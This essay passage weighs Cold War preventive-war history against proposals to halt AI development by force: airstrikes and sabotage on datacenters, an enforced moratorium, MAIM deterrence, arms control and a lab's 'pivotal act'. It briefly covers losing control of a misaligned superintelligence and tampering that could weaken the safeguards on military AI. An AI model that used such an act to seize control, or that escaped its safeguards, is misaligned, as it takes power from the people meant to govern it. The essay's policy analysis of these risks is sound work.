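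Attacking chip factories would be a poor way to stop a particular training run. The chips already in datacenters would keep working for years, while everyone else, including the attacker, would run short of new ones. Fighting over Taiwan could also draw the United States and China into the same war that an attack on AI might cause. Rendall and colleagues warn that an AI race would make a crisis over Taiwan more dangerous even if nobody planned to attack the factories.

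Sabotage might work without destroying anything. Delaney suggests that China could insert malicious code into an American training run, or just claim to have done so. American officials might then be afraid to let the finished AI control weapons, and so lose much of the military advantage they had hoped for. A bluff would take very little effort, though the developers might eventually find that nothing was wrong.

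### What makes it hard to stop

When Israel destroyed Osirak, Iraq lost most of what it had spent on the reactor. An AI developer can keep most of its progress even if its data center is destroyed. During training, it regularly saves the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behavior, so that it can resume after an ordinary breakdown. A model with a trillion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up 2 terabytes and fits on a pocket-sized drive. The extra data needed to resume training may be several times larger, but it is still easy to copy to another country.

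Suppose a training run needs 100,000 chips for three months and an attack comes halfway through. If the chips were all at one site, the attack destroyed them, and replacements took a year, the developer would lose that year but keep the first six weeks of work. If the chips were spread over several sites and the attack destroyed 60,000 of them, the remaining 40,000 would need three months and three weeks to finish the run instead of six weeks, a delay of a little over two months. This assumes that the surviving sites can work together efficiently, which is difficult but getting easier. Google had already trained a leading model across several datacenters by 2023.

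An attack achieves much less once training is finished. A developer needs far fewer chips to run a model than to train it, and copies may be in dozens of buildings. An attacker who wants to prevent a dangerous model from being built therefore has to act before its abilities are clear. Iran's 440 kilograms of enriched uranium raised a similar problem for its attackers, because the uranium was easier to protect than the plants that had enriched it. But a model, unlike uranium, can be copied to any number of places.

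A developer could also build datacenters underground, as the Emirati planners are considering. The American attack on Fordow, which was inside a mountain, needed 30,000-pound bombs that no other country had. Deep tunnels would probably protect chips from anything smaller. They would protect a working datacenter less well than they have protected Iran's uranium, which can be stored in a sealed tunnel, because a datacenter needs power and cooling from outside. An attacker who could not reach the chips could keep hitting the power supply. To keep running, the developer would need generators underground as well, and would still have to get rid of the heat.

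Better algorithms make destroying chips less effective. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed for a given ability falls by two-thirds each year. At that rate, a country that lost two-thirds of its chips and never replaced them could still train an equally capable model about a year later than planned. Researchers develop these methods mainly with ideas and ordinary computers, so bombing large datacenters would not stop them, and an attack might persuade them to keep their methods secret.

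A single successful attack might therefore delay a developer by a couple of months if it has spread out and made copies, or by a year or two if it has concentrated everything at one site and cannot buy more chips. Even the longer delay is shorter than the four or five years Robert Johnson expected from an attack on China in 1964, which he thought too little. A short delay could matter more for AI, if progress is so fast that a year decides who leads. The attacker would also have to keep attacking, as Harmon's committee had concluded about Soviet factories.

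Delaney describes an attack that could cause a longer delay. A nuclear weapon exploded high above the United States would produce an electromagnetic pulse that could damage power grids and electronics across much of the country. He thinks this could set AI back by years, and that the Americans probably could not intercept every warhead. The attack would also cut off electricity to hospitals, water systems and food supplies, so using it to raise e would also raise C enormously.

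### Retaliation by nuclear-armed states

Iraq, Syria and Iran had no nuclear weapons when Israel and the United States bombed them, and China had none when Robert Johnson advised against an attack. The United States and China, which lead in AI, both have them. An attack on either country's datacenters could lead to a nuclear war, so C has to include that possibility.

Let w be the chance that an attack causes a nuclear war, and count the harm from such a war as 1. Suppose an American official thinks Chinese dominance would be half as bad, has a 30 per cent chance of happening, and would become 15 per cent less likely after an attack. The expected benefit is 0.5 × 0.3 × 0.15, or about 0.02, so even if the attack did no other harm, it would be worth making only if w were below about 2 per cent. For someone who fears human extinction and thinks it five times as bad as a nuclear war, the limit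 is about 22 per cent, given the same initial chance and the same reduction. That person would be right to accept more risk, but would have less reason to expect a 15 per cent reduction unless the attacker also stopped its own dangerous projects.

Nobody knows what w would be. Nuclear-armed states do not automatically answer conventional attacks with nuclear weapons. Egypt and Syria attacked Israeli forces in 1973, and Iran has repeatedly fired missiles at Israeli cities since 2024. In June 2025 Ukrainian drones destroyed Russian bombers that could carry nuclear weapons. India and Pakistan, both nuclear-armed, attacked each other's territory with missiles and aircraft in May 2025 and stopped after four days. A limited attack on an isolated datacenter might also end without a nuclear response.

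An American attack on China would be harder to keep limited. China has built both large groups of datacenters and fields of nuclear missile silos in Inner Mongolia and Gansu. Chinese officers who saw missiles heading there would have only minutes to judge whether the targets were datacenters or silos. China says it will never use nuclear weapons first, but its leaders might believe that a nuclear attack had already begun. A Chinese attack on the United States could also escalate. In its 2018 Nuclear Posture Review, the Pentagon said that America might consider using nuclear weapons after a significant non-nuclear attack, and gave attacks on civilian infrastructure as an example.

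Delaney adds that AI infrastructure is closely tied to a country's economic and military power, so a government might see an attack on it as a larger blow than the attacker intended. A datacenter that trains a model may also serve banks, hospitals and the army. The victim would have to guess whether the attacker wanted to stop one project or was preparing for a general war, and would probably not trust the attacker's word.

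#### What retaliation does to the threat

The higher C is, the less reason the target has to believe the threat, as critics of MAIM pointed out. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine the United States or China going to war to stop a nuclear-armed rival from doing something that looks harmless. But they think either country might risk nuclear war to prevent the other from gaining a decisive advantage, especially if the rival's AIs were clearly improving themselves rapidly. They cite the Cuban missile crisis, when the United States accepted such a risk to have Soviet missiles removed.

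But Kennedy began with a naval blockade rather than an airstrike. The blockade raised the risk of war without making war certain, and it left Khrushchev time to withdraw. Kennedy could also see from photographs whether the missiles were leaving. A government threatening an AI project would find it much harder to check whether its rival had stopped.

In 1969, the Soviet Union made a threat closer to the ones that writers on AI discuss. After fighting on the Chinese border, a Soviet diplomat asked an American official how the United States would react to a Soviet attack on China's nuclear sites. China had a small arsenal by then, but little ability to reach Moscow with it. Chinese leaders took the danger seriously enough to prepare for war and leave Beijing for a time. The threat seems to have helped lead them to talks about the border, but it did not persuade them to give up nuclear weapons,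 which might deter future threats. The Soviets never attacked, and China continued to build bombs.

Delaney expects that China would also start small, with cyberattacks and minor sabotage, and that each step would make the threat of the next more believable. He thinks this could overcome American doubts, which might be strong because China has issued many "final warnings" that led to little. But gradual escalation gives the target time to copy its weights, spread out its chips and improve its security. So the state that most needs to prove its threats are serious may lose much of its ability to carry them out in the process. Sabotage has not always caused much delay. The Stuxnet malware destroyed roughly a thousand centrifuges at Natanz, about a tenth of the total, and Iran soon replaced them.

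Delaney thinks there is a 70 per cent chance that China would expect American superintelligence to leave it powerless. If China did expect this, he thinks there is about a 60 per cent chance that it would act and delay American AI by at least six months. He gives a 60 per cent chance that the United States would then back down rather than risk a world war, which leaves a 40 per cent chance that it would refuse. The chance of the whole sequence, ending with the United States backing down, is about one in four. Delaney takes the idea seriously, but he makes clear that these figures are guesses.

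An attacker could try to lower w by choosing targets outside its rival's territory. Iran hit American-owned datacenters in the Gulf, and the United States did not respond with nuclear weapons. But the two countries were already at war, so this is weak evidence of how the United States would react to a similar attack in peacetime. Stargate UAE is also near Al Dhafra Air Base, which hosts American troops, and a missile that missed the datacenter could kill them. A developer who wanted protection from attack might choose such a place deliberately, because an attacker would have to consider how the United States would respond, even though the Emirates have no nuclear weapons.

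## What the refusal of preventive war implies for AI

Truman and Eisenhower both rejected preventive war, and the disaster its advocates expected never came. People who oppose using force against AI could conclude that the advocates' argument was wrong, that governments will not act on such an argument even when it is right, or that making the argument does harm. The American record partly supports all three conclusions, but each has important exceptions when applied to AI.

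### A refusal is not a refutation

NSC 68, the 1950 paper by Nitze's group for the National Security Council, rejected an attack but accepted much of the case for one. It said the Soviet threat would rise "steadily and rather rapidly". It disagreed with advocates of preventive war about whether an attack would remove the threat and whether anything else could. The refusal is therefore evidence about e, C and the value of the alternative, as well-informed officials judged them in 1950. It is weaker evidence about p, the probability of disaster without force.

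The decades of peace that followed provided better evidence about p, and they count heavily against the view that war was nearly certain. American officials had named 1952, 1953 and 1954 as years of special danger, and all three passed without a Soviet attack. But NSC 68 had expressed the hope that rearmament would push the dangerous date "into the future", and the United States did rearm. If people act on a warning and the date then passes quietly, the warning may still have been sound. The same will be true of forecasts about AI if governments or companies slow its development.

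It is hard to say how much the advocates' mistake should lower confidence in predictions of disaster from AI. Someone with no idea how often confident predictions of this kind come true might start by treating every frequency from never to always as equally likely. One failure would then lower the expected frequency from a half to a third. A one-in-three chance of extinction would still be a very strong reason to act. Adding other failed prophecies would lower the figure further, but a fair list would also include correct warnings that people ignored, such as Churchill's about Hitler.

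The advocates of preventive war were most clearly wrong in assuming that the West could not deter the Soviet Union for long. A state that fears a rival's obedient AI could make the same mistake, because the rival's leaders would still have cities to lose. The lesson applies much less to a misaligned superintelligence, which people might have no way to deter. Someone could therefore reject the arguments for attacking the Soviet Union and China's datacenters for the same reason, and still think the danger of losing control of AI is as great as Yudkowsky believes.

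### Whether governments would act if the argument were right

The United States had an unusually good opportunity for preventive war in the late 1940s and did not take it. Burdette and Demelash's *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI* applies their framework for preventive attacks to three scenarios. It finds that the probability of war is low in absolute terms, and that a state would be more likely to attack to preserve its own monopoly on AGI than to prevent a rival from gaining one. The United States did not fight to preserve its atomic monopoly, but a country with AGI might expect to win with much smaller losses.

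However, showing that governments refuse preventive war even when the argument for it is right requires a case in which it was right. The Rhineland crisis, which Russell and other advocates had in mind, is a better candidate than the Cold War. In March 1936, Hitler sent troops into the Rhineland, which two treaties required Germany to keep demilitarised. France had the stronger army but did nothing, and Britain did not want it to act. If an early war would have prevented the later one, both governments missed the chance, even though they would have been enforcing an agreement. This should worry supporters of an enforced moratorium, which depends on governments responding quickly when a country breaks the rules.

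Governments have also acted on the argument. Israel and the United States have attacked the nuclear programmes of weaker countries, and Rendall and colleagues note that states have gone to war because they feared a rival would gain a decisive advantage. The American refusal seems to fit a narrower pattern, in which governments avoid preventive attacks on countries that could do terrible harm to them or their allies.

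Even that restraint may depend on having another choice. NSC 68 considered what would happen if the United States withdrew to the Western Hemisphere while the Soviet Union took over most of Europe and Asia. It predicted that many Americans who found a surprise attack repugnant in 1950 might favour one once they were isolated and outmatched, in "a desperate attempt to alter decisively the balance of power". A government that believed its rival was weeks away from superintelligence, and that had no treaty or defence to rely on, might change its mind in the same way.

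A pivotal act would not require a government's decision, so the restraint of presidents is little protection against a company whose staff think, as some of the people Critch met did, that they have to act alone.

### Whether making the argument does harm

Truman's government disowned loose talk about preventive war, and Eisenhower's planners worried that the Soviets might attack if they believed such talk. But there is little evidence that the public debate changed what the Soviets did. Hiroshima was reason enough for Stalin to order an all-out effort to build a bomb in August 1945.

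The advocates did more obvious harm to their own case. Perkins finds that many of Russell's critics missed that his call for war was conditional. The American journalist I. F. Stone paraphrased it sarcastically as "why not drop one more bomb on Russia before it is too late". VICE made a similar mistake about Yudkowsky in 2023, as did the writers of several headlines about Stokes in 2026. When reporters omit the condition, they omit what the other side could do to avoid an attack, so the threat causes fear without giving anyone a reason to comply.

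Keeping quiet about a plan also shields it from criticism. Gentile observes that American leaders who favoured preventive war were often cryptic about it, because striking first went against a powerful national ideal. The idea still influenced military planning, where the public could not challenge it. Matthews advocated it openly, and within a week Truman had publicly rejected it. TIME then explained why, as a military matter, such a war in 1950 would be "a blunder of tragic proportions". Yudkowsky's refusal to describe the pivotal act he has in mind prevents that kind of scrutiny.

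The harm the argument does also depends on who makes it. Matthews ran the Navy, so Moscow had some reason to wonder whether he spoke for the president. Most people who write about stopping AI by force hold no office, so foreign governments have less reason to treat their essays as plans. For the reasons Critch gave, the risk would be much greater if the head of a leading laboratory hinted at disabling its competitors. A treaty is different because it can deter anyone only if its members discuss enforcement openly.

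### How the reasons for refusal carry over

American officials and historians have given five main reasons for the refusal. The table shows whether each applies to the three kinds of proposal about AI.

| Reason for refusal | Pivotal acts | Enforced moratorium | Strikes on a rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aversion to striking first | Partly. The act might kill few people, but a small group would be using force against everyone without authority. | Partly. A member has accepted the rules in advance, but a country that never joined has not. | Yes. The attacker would start the fighting over a danger that might never arrive. |
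| Lack of means | Yes, for now. Nobody has an AI that could do it, but this reason disappears if someone builds one. | Partly. A coalition could find and destroy large datacenters, but not small hidden ones or better algorithms. | Partly. Missiles can destroy a datacenter, but the rival can keep copies of its models and rebuild. |
| Exposed allies | Partly. A country that lost its computers might retaliate against the group's home country and its allies. | Mostly no, if the great powers are all members. Yes, if the target is a nuclear-armed outsider. | Yes. American allies in Asia are within range of Chinese missiles. |
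| No plan for the aftermath | Yes. Someone would have to stop people from making new chips, perhaps for decades. | Partly. Inspections and limits would already exist, but nobody knows when the ban could end. | Yes. The rival would probably try again in secret, and the attacker's own AI projects would continue. |
| A workable alternative | Disputed. Critch hopes that outside regulation can work, while Yudkowsky doubts it would come in time. | Partly. The ban is itself an alternative to war, but airstrikes still have to be better than sanctions and chip controls. | Yes. Deterrence, export controls, talks and better-protected datacenters are all available. |

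The strength of the reasons that apply matters more than their number. Nitze's group thought its moral and political objections ruled out an attack even without the military ones, so a single reason may be enough to reject one. Strikes on a rival come closest to the proposal Truman rejected, and nearly all the reasons for rejecting it still apply.

Lack of means is the least reliable reason for restraint, because it can disappear. The United States was no longer short of bombs by 1954, so Eisenhower needed other reasons to refuse preventive war. If a laboratory built an AI that could carry out a pivotal act, it would lose the practical objection just when it was most tempted to act. It would then need a better reason for restraint, such as its lack of authority or its inability to govern what came next.

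Aversion to striking first might also be weaker if an attack harmed only machines. NSC 68 expected Americans to recoil from a surprise attack that would have killed a great many people, and they might not react the same way to burnt-out chips. Dialogue Review doubts that the public would necessarily object to one all-powerful AI, since people already seem fairly comfortable with digital monopolies. That is weak evidence, because people can stop using a dominant search engine but could not opt out of a pivotal act.

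The position of allies has changed more. NSC 68 observed that for Western Europe a total war would mean, "initially, Soviet occupation". A war over datacenters would not necessarily begin with an invasion of American allies, but allies that host American bases would share the danger created by a strike they might have had no say in.

### Brodie's criticism of total solutions

Bernard Brodie wrote *Strategy in the Missile Age* (1959) while working at RAND. Its chapter "The Wish for Total Solutions" covers preventive war, pre-emptive attack and massive retaliation, the American threat to answer even local aggression with nuclear weapons. These ideas appealed to people because they seemed to offer security through one drastic decision, without decades of managing a danger.

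The case for preventive war rests on several claims that can each sound plausible: that the enemy will grow stronger, that a total war is bound to come, that the side that strikes first will win, and that the result will be better than waiting. If such an argument has five claims, each 90 per cent likely given the ones before it, the chance that all five are true is about 59 per cent. Someone who treats each claim as settled can therefore feel certain about acting even though there is about a two-in-five chance that at least one claim is false.

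Such an argument also leaves out the conviction and public support that Brodie thought a preventive war would require. Arms Control Wonk's *Brodie Wonkathon* (2012), a selection of passages by the arms control expert Michael Krepon, quotes Brodie's view that the president would need an "extraordinary, indeed almost boundless" degree of conviction. Brodie thought the public would support really bold action only out of great anger or great fright, and a preventive war has to begin before the enemy has given people much cause for either.

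He also agreed with Thucydides that peace is better than war partly because it is "much more predictable". An advocate of preventive war has to forecast both what will happen without a war and how the war will go, and is more likely to be badly wrong about the war.

Finally, Brodie found it "somewhat bizarre" to choose a terrible course now because "we or our heirs would be too stupid" to handle the problem later. The argument for preventive war assumes that today's leaders are wise enough to start a nuclear war and control its consequences, but that neither they nor their successors will be wise enough to avoid one. Later leaders had options that the advocates had dismissed, including better protection for retaliatory forces.

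A pivotal act is a total solution. Yudkowsky would reply that after a failure with superintelligence, no later generation would be left to do better. This is a serious answer, but it does not fully answer Brodie's point, which also concerns what people might learn before the disaster. Whether they would have time to learn enough depends on how soon superintelligence arrives and how much warning they get.

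The criticism applies less to an enforced moratorium, which would need inspectors, negotiations and repairs for as long as it lasted. In that respect it resembles deterrence, the policy Brodie preferred. He wrote that people expect a deterrent to be "always ready to spring while going permanently unused", and Yudkowsky hopes the same of the airstrikes he proposes. But a president would need far more conviction to bomb a country that had attacked nobody than to retaliate after an attack, so the threat would be harder to believe.

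The criticism of preventive war applies best to strikes on a rival's AI. Brodie warned that the United States could make an opponent "fear us too much", especially if the opponent feared that it was too ready to act. Under MAIM, a state that advertises its readiness to sabotage AI projects runs this risk.

However, Brodie also said that total nuclear war "is to be avoided at almost any cost", as quoted in Arms Control Wonk (2018). He thought "a large chance" that such a war would destroy everything worth fighting for was reason enough to avoid it. MIRI reasons in much the same way about superintelligence. But Brodie's principle also counts against bombing a nuclear power if that carries a large chance of total war, and it gives no guidance to someone who believes that bombing and not bombing both carry a large chance of catastrophe.

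### The comparison with arms control

Defenders of an enforced moratorium can answer that their proposal is closer to arms control than to preventive war. In 1950 the Soviet Union stood to gain from becoming stronger, and the United States stood to lose. But if a misaligned superintelligence would kill everyone, no country gains by building one, and a ban also protects the people of the country that breaks it. Rendall and colleagues similarly argue that China and the United States both have a vital interest in avoiding a race, and note that many proposals for restraining AI have precedents in plans to control nuclear weapons.

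One way to test this answer is to ask whether the countries threatening force would accept the same limits. MIRI's draft agreement passes this test because it would bind them too. A state that bombed its rival's datacenters while expanding its own would be seeking an advantage, even if it cited a shared danger. A group planning a pivotal act would also fail the test, because it would have to keep the most powerful AI at least long enough to use it.

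The comparison depends on the target also believing in the danger. If Chinese officials thought superintelligence would be safe, an American demand to stop would look like an attempt to keep China behind. The Soviets regarded the Baruch Plan with similar suspicion, and they were partly right about American motives. NSC 68 advised that, for some time after the American build-up began, any offer to negotiate a general settlement "could be only a tactic", useful partly for winning public support.

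NSC 68 also raised two practical problems that would affect an AI treaty. Nitze's group wanted agreements that the Soviets could not break without detection and an effective response. It also worried about the order of disarmament. Giving up atomic weapons would weaken the Americans more than the Soviets, who had larger conventional forces, so the group wanted to control both kinds of weapon at the same time. A limit on training runs would likewise set back the leading country more, so the United States might want something in return, such as limits on other Chinese forces. That would make an agreement fairer from the American point of view but harder to reach.

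Nitze's group was too pessimistic about arms control. It thought effective control of atomic energy would require a change in the Soviet system. Without such a change, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to ban most nuclear tests in 1963 and to limit their long-range missiles in 1972. Each could check the other's compliance largely from outside its territory, with satellites and instruments that detected explosions. These agreements were much more modest than the Baruch Plan. They offer some encouragement to supporters of an AI treaty, but they are poor precedents for enforcing one with airstrikes, because neither authorised anyone to bomb a violator.

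Rendall and colleagues doubt that limits on AI would last indefinitely even if countries could verify them, because algorithms keep improving. They think steering AI towards uses that help defenders may be more feasible. This would reduce the danger without requiring every country to stop, although nobody knows whether defenders could keep the advantage against a superintelligence.

Arms control could also limit sabotage. According to the Modern War Institute, false data and other tampering could damage the safeguards that keep an advanced military AI under control, and might accidentally release a runaway superintelligence. The institute suggests that nuclear powers might treat some kinds of interference as off limits. Their shared fear of misaligned AI would then give them a reason to give up some of the attacks that MAIM relies on.

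### Political prospects

Leaders in 1950 refused to attack the Soviet Union even though they had seen what atomic bombs did to Hiroshima and Nagasaki and knew the Soviets had tested one. Leaders asked to use force over AI have much less evidence of the danger. The Modern War Institute contrasts the atomic bomb, whose effects everyone could see at once, with technologies such as electricity, which took decades to spread and change societies. Superintelligence might arrive without any single event that convinces everyone of the danger.

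Rendall and colleagues expect policymakers to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction while it remains theoretical. They think this may lower the risk of a preventive war, but it also makes leaders less likely to prevent a loss of control over AI by peaceful means. Doubts about the danger persist even though many leading experts signed a 2023 statement that placed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

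Officials who take AI seriously may worry more about losing to a rival. Rendall and colleagues quote Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang's warning that governments might accept a "double-digit risk of losing control" rather than fall behind, much as some people during the Cold War would rather have been "dead than Red". They also cite Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who argues that the story of China racing for superintelligence is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". If he is right, the Americans could be repeating their mistake of 1950, when they overestimated how many bombs the Soviets had. But China might start racing if it believed the United States was racing.

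Brodie's remark about anger and fright suggests that opinion could change quickly after a disaster. The incidents of 2026 frightened many people in the industry, but the response so far has been calls for slower development and more oversight. In September, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, in which he proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry, and cooperating internationally. Anthropic committed to the evaluators without waiting for others. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, agreed with the aim and promised to match that commitment, according to ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (2026).

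President Trump played down the calls for a slowdown, and Rendall and colleagues note that his administration opposes regulation partly for fear of losing ground to competitors. But the administration has not consistently acted as though it were in a race, since it has loosened controls on selling advanced chips to China. This also suggests that it does not consider Chinese AI dangerous enough to bomb, since it would presumably stop the chip sales first.

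On 29 September, Trump and the heads of six technology companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) describes a voluntary arrangement that calls for internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board, but has no legal force. The auditors might discover a dangerous project earlier than outsiders would, but the accord gives nobody the power to stop it.

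Four days earlier, after a summit between Trump and Xi Jinping, the United States had announced a channel for reporting AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" with China, according to Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). China's statement called the dialogue the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". The two governments planned to hold their next exchange by November, but neither has agreed to limit its training runs. The incident channel resembles the hotline that Washington and Moscow set up in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis, and could help either side explain an accident before the other mistook it for an attack.
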